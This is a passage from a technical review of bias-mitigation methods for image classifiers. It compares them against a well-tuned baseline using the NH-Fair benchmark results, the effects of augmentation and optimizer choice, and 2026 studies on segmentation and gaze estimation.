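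They also describe levelling down as a temporary form of pressure. When opponents sued to stop same-sex marriages in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. Similarly, a developer could withhold good performance from a company's largest group of customers until the model works acceptably for everyone. This makes sense only if the developer does it openly and for a limited time, which isn't how a penalty in a loss function works.

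Higher accuracy doesn't always benefit the people concerned. The harm from a face recognition error depends on how the system is used, and in police searches a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. A group might reasonably prefer a system that recognises its members less often if that also means fewer false matches.

Finally, the evidence that every group does worse depends on accurate labels. Suppose 100 of 200 patients are ill but the records show only 75 of them as ill. A classifier that reproduces the records has a measured accuracy of 100% but misses 25 ill patients. One that correctly classifies all 200 patients has a measured accuracy of 87.5%. If both groups' records contain such errors, switching to the better classifier lowers measured accuracy in both groups, which looks like levelling down. Testing on a smaller set of images with verified diagnoses would show that the second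 classifier is better. For a target such as "attractive", there is no correct answer to check the labels against, so neither a smaller gap nor a higher worst-group accuracy can show that anyone is better served.

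## How the methods compare with a well-tuned baseline

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from the papers that proposed the methods, and they can't be used to rank the methods. The papers differ in their targets, measures, amount of tuning and how they pick the final model. Even their scores for ordinary training differ. On CelebA, with "attractive" as the target and gender as the attribute, Jung and colleagues measured an equalized odds gap of 21.0 points for an ordinary network, and Park and colleagues measured 27.8. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports 70.8, apparently because it adds the true and false positive gaps instead of averaging them. Halving that figure gives 35.4, which is still higher than the other two, perhaps because *FFB* shrinks the photographs to 48 by 48 pixels. Even with the halved figure, the baselines span 14 points, more than the difference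 between many competing methods.

A method's margin over its own baseline isn't a reliable measure of how well the method works, because a badly tuned baseline inflates it. Worst-group accuracy can also mislead. Iurada, Bucci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness Meets Cross-Domain Learning* that it can rise while accuracy for the better-served group rises more, which widens the gap.

### Earlier comparisons

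Several research teams have compared many methods under the same conditions. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) got their best results from domain-independent training and found adversarial training disappointing. In the domain-independent method, as Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues describe it in *VB-Mitigator*, all groups share one encoder, but each has its own output layer, and a training image uses only its own group's outputs. Later tests were less favourable to this method. When Zietlow and colleagues gave a CelebA network separate outputs for men and women, worst-group accuracy and the equal opportunity gap hardly changed.

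MEDFAIR (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2023) compared methods with ordinary training on medical images. No method was significantly fairer, but the rule for choosing the final model made a real difference to fairness.

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 tasks, four of which used images of faces. The best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness came from penalizing the model's predictions using HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence that FairNVT also uses. This penalty hadn't been a popular baseline before. Developers could generally control the tradeoff by changing a penalty's weight, except with adversarial training. The plots for images compare three penalties with ordinary training and leave out the adversarial methods.

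Iurada and colleagues compared three fairness algorithms with 14 methods from cross-domain learning, which aims to help a network trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, work on another, such as sketches. They treated each demographic group as a separate kind of image. On five datasets of faces and medical images, some of the cross-domain methods did better than the fairness algorithms.

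### The NH-Fair benchmark

Tan and colleagues built NH-Fair (ICLR 2026) to compare methods with an ordinary network tuned just as thoroughly. Its seven image datasets are CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace, HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k, Facet and Waterbirds. The network must predict wavy hair in CelebA and whether a face is visible in Facet, which has about 30,000 images. In Waterbirds, the background takes the place of a sensitive attribute.

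Every method started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each method on each dataset, the researchers ran 100 to 200 trials with different settings, including the learning rate, the optimizer and the method's own parameters. Training lasted at most 100 epochs and stopped early if validation results didn't improve for ten epochs in a row. The whole study took over 10,000 GPU hours.

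Selecting the final models took two steps, both based on validation images. The first picked the ordinary network. Among all the ordinary runs, the researchers noted the best accuracy that each group reached in any run, and took the run closest to that ideal pair. Here is an invented example, in which the ideal pair is 94% and 91%:

| Ordinary run | Group 0 | Group 1 | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
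| First | 94% | 86% | 5.0 |
| Second | 92% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Third | 90% | 91% | 4.0 |

The rule picks the second run, although the first has the best accuracy for group 0 and the third has the smallest gap. The second step sorts each fairness method's runs into four zones, according to how they compare with this baseline:

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Example (baseline 92% and 90%) |
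|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | gains | gains | 93% and 91% |
| Sub-optimal | loses | gains | 91% and 90.5% |
| Degradation | loses | loses | 91% and 89% |
| Unwanted | gains | loses | 93% and 89% |

The comparison represents each method by its run in the optimal zone with the smallest accuracy gap. If a method has no runs in that zone, the comparison uses the sub-optimal run with the smallest gap or, failing that, the degraded run closest to the baseline. This rule is a sensible guard against levelling down, but it can select a run that is worse for both groups. For example, it selects a run with accuracies of 92.5% and 91.5% over one with 95% and 93% because the gap is smaller. The rule also ignores equalized odds, so the equalized odds results below aren't the best each method could achieve.

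### Scores on faces and skin lesions

The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent or percentage points. The last column shows the equalized odds scores of Tan and colleagues converted into gaps, so lower is better.

| CelebA, wavy hair, by gender | Accuracy | Worst group | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.6 | 83.8 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| Gap regularizer | 85.6 | 83.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
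| LAFTR (adversarial) | 86.6 | 83.7 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| FSCL (contrastive) | 85.6 | 82.6 | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| Resampling | 86.4 | 83.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.1 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 | 83.9 | 6.8 | 18.3 |

| Fitzpatrick17k, malignancy, by skin type | AUC | Worst group | AUC gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7 | 88.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Gap regularizer | 89.6 | 88.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
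| LAFTR (adversarial) | 91.0 | 89.7 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| FSCL (contrastive) | 90.7 | 89.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Resampling | 90.8 | 89.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Group DRO | 90.7 | 90.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| RandAugment | 91.3 | 90.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

On CelebA, only the gap regularizer made a large difference. It raised the equalized odds score from 81.9 to 93.9, which cuts the gap by two thirds, and lowered accuracy by about one point. Someone who cares about equal error rates might well accept that loss. But accuracy fell for both groups, by 0.6 points in the worse-served group and 1.4 in the other. The benchmark doesn't report true positive rates, so we can't tell whether the network now recognizes wavy hair more often in the group where it used to miss it, or less often in the other. The result also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five runs.

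FSCL lost the same amount of accuracy and narrowed the equalized odds gap by only 3.5 points. Its accuracy gap grew, which can happen when a class is more common in one group. On this task, the gap regularizer did at least as well as FSCL on every measure in the table.

The differences on Fitzpatrick17k are harder to interpret because the AUC gaps range from 1.8 to 3.6 points and most of their standard deviations are between 1 and 2. The AUC of the worst group is a little more informative. LAFTR, FSCL, Group DRO and RandAugment all raised it by more than a point.

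On the other skin dataset, HAM10000, the gap regularizer had an equalized odds gap of only 1.9 points and a demographic parity gap of 3.3, probably because most of its networks gave every lesion the same label. Both standard deviations are almost exactly twice the mean gap, as they would be if four of the five runs had a gap of zero and the fifth didn't. Networks with gaps of exactly zero on a test set of about 1,000 images were almost certainly giving every lesion the same label, presumably "benign", since 86% of the lesions were benign. If so, they would detect no cancers at their usual threshold. AUC fell by just 3.4 points, to 85.0, but it depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it can stay high even when every image gets the same label.

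### How often both groups gained

Tan and colleagues chose every model on validation images and then checked which zone it fell into on test images. These are the numbers of datasets, out of seven:

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served gains | Both groups lose | Only the better-served gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
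| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap regularizer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A method no better or worse than ordinary training would improve both groups by chance on about two datasets in seven, or on three or four if the groups' scores always rose and fell together. So the counts for LAFTR and resampling are unremarkable, and FSCL's is only mildly encouraging. One of LAFTR's three successes is also doubtful. Its accuracy on Facet averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary training, but the standard deviation was 7.5 points, which is consistent with four runs near 67% and one near 86%.

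Validation results predicted test results poorly. Excluding RandAugment, the methods fell into the same zone on validation and test images only about half the time. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced by group, improved both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets.

The search range may explain the gap regularizer's poor results. The search sampled penalty weights uniformly from 0.01 to 5, a range in which less than 2% of values are below 0.1, so most trials probably used strong penalties. With a weight near zero, the method is the same as ordinary training, so a thorough search should find settings that do no harm. A search concentrated on small weights might have found better models, though probably with smaller fairness gains.

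The comparison did not include FairALM, FairBatch, the distillation method MFD or the newer contrastive methods. Of the methods tested, the gap regularizer is closest to FairALM, but it has a fixed weight instead of a multiplier. Resampling and Group DRO are closest to FairBatch. The Group DRO result may not apply to the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, because they gave each cell its own weight, while Tan and colleagues describe weights for groups. If Tan and colleagues weighted whole backgrounds, that would explain why Group DRO left an equalized odds gap of 32.7 points on Waterbirds, hardly less than the 33.5 points with ordinary training. Resampling, whose search included balancing by class and background together, cut the gap to 9.1 points.

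### What the significance tests can show

Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods don't significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. They ranked 13 methods, including ordinary training, on each dataset and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow, and a Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. Two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference, which for $k$ methods and $N$ datasets is

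$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 3.31\sqrt{\frac{13 \times 14}{6 \times 7}} \approx 6.9$$

where $q = 3.31$ is the constant for 13 methods at the usual 5% level. Ordinary training has an average rank of about 6 on accuracy, on worst-group accuracy and on the accuracy gap. A method that came first on all seven datasets would have an average rank of 1, which would put it at most six places ahead. On these three measures, then, no method could have been significantly better than ordinary training, however well it did. The test can still separate good methods from bad ones. But the lack of a significant advantage over ordinary training is no evidence that the methods are useless, and the averages and zone counts are a better basis for judging them.

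### How much the baseline can gain from tuning

Some choices that have nothing to do with fairness matter as much as the fairness methods. Tan and colleagues repeated ordinary training with four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes of the weights:

| Optimizer | CelebA, accuracy gap | Fitzpatrick17k, worst-group AUC | Waterbirds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 6.8 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
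| Adam | 7.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| AdamW | 7.7 | 90.5 | 87.1 |
| Adagrad | 7.3 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

On CelebA, switching from Adam to SGD narrowed the accuracy gap by 1.1 points. Adding the gap regularizer to the tuned baseline narrowed it by another 0.9 points. A paper that compared the same regularized network with a baseline trained with Adam could have reported a 2.0-point reduction, more than half of it due to the optimizer.

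The main comparison included only SGD and Adam as optimizers, so even this baseline could have been stronger. On Fitzpatrick17k, ordinary training with AdamW had a higher worst-group AUC than all but one of the 13 alternatives, including RandAugment. Those methods might also have improved with AdamW, but nobody has tested that. The batch size was also fixed at 256, and reducing it to 128 raised the result of ordinary training on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 88.1%.

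Across datasets and measures, the choice of optimizer had a larger effect than batch size or network depth in 23 of 35 comparisons. Starting from pretrained weights improved overall performance, most of all on small datasets such as Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds, but didn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups.

The rule for choosing among trained networks also affects the gap. On HAM10000, picking the ordinary run with the best overall AUC gave a gap of 5.3 points between age groups. Picking the run closest to the ideal pair reduced the gap to 4.1 points and gave a slightly higher overall AUC. This fits MEDFAIR's finding, and the only extra work is measuring each group separately.

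### Augmentation as a rival

RandAugment was the only method to improve results for both groups on all seven test sets, although it wasn't designed for fairness. It applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images and needs no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes because these could alter the apparent skin type. RandAugment made training about 2% slower, compared with 46% for LAFTR.

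The gains are mostly small. The worst group's gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs only on FairFace (1.4 points) and Fitzpatrick17k (1.8 points of AUC). On CelebA the worst group gained 0.1 points, and on HAM10000 its average AUC was unchanged. A single method with no real effect would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding seven times out of seven, even if the two groups' results always rose and fell together. The chance that at least one of 13 such methods would do so is up to 10%. But Zietlow and colleagues had already found that RandAugment raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by a point, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

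RandAugment improved recognition for nearly everyone but didn't make performance more equal. The accuracy or AUC gap grew on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group usually gained more. The parity and equalized odds gaps changed little, so the paper's claim that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains" is too strong.

A network trained with RandAugment still minimizes average loss and ignores groups, so it arguably belongs in the baseline. That changes the verdict on the fairness methods. In a preliminary test, the researchers combined RandAugment with Group DRO and with MCDP, a penalty on the largest local difference between the groups' scores. These are the accuracies on UTKFace, with race as the attribute:

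| Training | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 94.0% | 2.3 |
| RandAugment | 92.2% | 94.5% | 2.3 |
| RandAugment and Group DRO | 92.2% | 93.8% | 1.6 |
| RandAugment and MCDP | 92.2% | 93.9% | 1.7 |

Compared with RandAugment alone, the combinations did not improve the worse-served group's score and lowered the other group's by 0.7 points. These differences are close to the variation between runs. On HAM10000, the combinations also had a lower worst-group AUC than RandAugment alone. They do look successful compared with ordinary training, and Tan and colleagues call them fairness without harm.

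### Large vision-language models

Large models that answer questions about images might make these methods unnecessary, since they learn from far more varied data. Tan and colleagues tested twelve such models from 2024 and 2025 without any further training. On UTKFace, all twelve recognized gender more accurately than the tuned network, at 96% to 98% against 93%. On wavy hair, none matched it, with accuracies from 43% to 84%. Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. Between the smallest and largest versions of LLaVA, the average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Rewording the question usually made little difference, with a few extreme exceptions. One version of Google's Gemma 3 had a gap of 1.8 points on wavy hair with one wording and 23.6 with another. The test images may also have been in these models' training data, which would inflate their accuracy.

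### Evidence from other image tasks

Two studies from 2026 tested some of the same ideas outside classification. In segmentation, a network marks which pixels belong to an object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, asked what happens when the labels of one group are systematically wrong. On CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 faces, they shrank the outlines of half the women and left the men's alone. In PhC-U373, a set of microscope images of cells, they gave one artificial group looser outlines. In IMA++, a set of skin lesions, they gave half the darker-skinned patients outlines from annotators who draw loosely. Each entry gives the average IoU and then the gap between groups, both measured against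 the more trustworthy outlines:

| Method, 2026 | CelebAMask-HQ | PhC-U373 | IMA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0 / 5.7 | 91.9 / 3.6 | 79.8 / 13.9 |
| Adversarial training | 92.4 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 3.7 | 80.3 / 13.9 |
| Matching with MMD | 92.8 / 6.3 | 91.7 / 3.9 | 80.0 / 13.0 |
| Reference labelling style | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

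On the face images, none of the three standard methods did better than ordinary training. On the cell images, they slightly narrowed the gap between groups and raised average performance. On the lesion images, they narrowed the gap by about 6 points but lowered the average, so the better-served group must have done worse.

The last row is the researchers' own method, which addresses the cause of the disparity. During training, the network receives each image along with its group, so it can learn two styles of outline. At test time, it treats every image as if it came from the group with reliable labels. This worked much better on the faces and lesions, but it requires knowing which group's labels are reliable.

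Biased labels also distort the measured gap, so a developer who has only those labels can see the gap shrink while the true gap grows. When Parikh and colleagues raised the share of altered outlines among women from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the altered labels fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, studied networks that estimate where a person is looking. They added labels for gender and ethnicity to two datasets. In Gaze360, the one they used for training, images of people labelled Caucasian outnumber those labelled Afro-American by about nine to one. All five networks they tested made larger errors on the smaller group.

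They then tried three remedies based on group size: duplicating images from small groups, sampling them more often and giving them more weight in the loss. For each remedy they made 160 comparisons between groups, across networks, datasets, pairs of groups and measures. Fairness improved in fewer than half of these (68 to 77, depending on the remedy), although some measures were already at their limit and had little room to change.

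The results depended on the network. With PureGaze, sampling small groups more often cut the average error for people labelled Afro-American from 12.3 to 11.7 degrees but raised it for those labelled Caucasian from 10.7 to 11.0. With CrossGaze, duplicating images raised the error for both groups and widened the gap between them from 0.8 to 1.5 degrees. Akgül and colleagues suggest that contrast or lighting may make eyes harder to see in some groups' images, which repeating the same images can't fix. They didn't test penalties on the gap, adversaries or contrastive losses. All three of their remedies set the weights before training, so the study doesn't show whether adaptive sampling would have done better.
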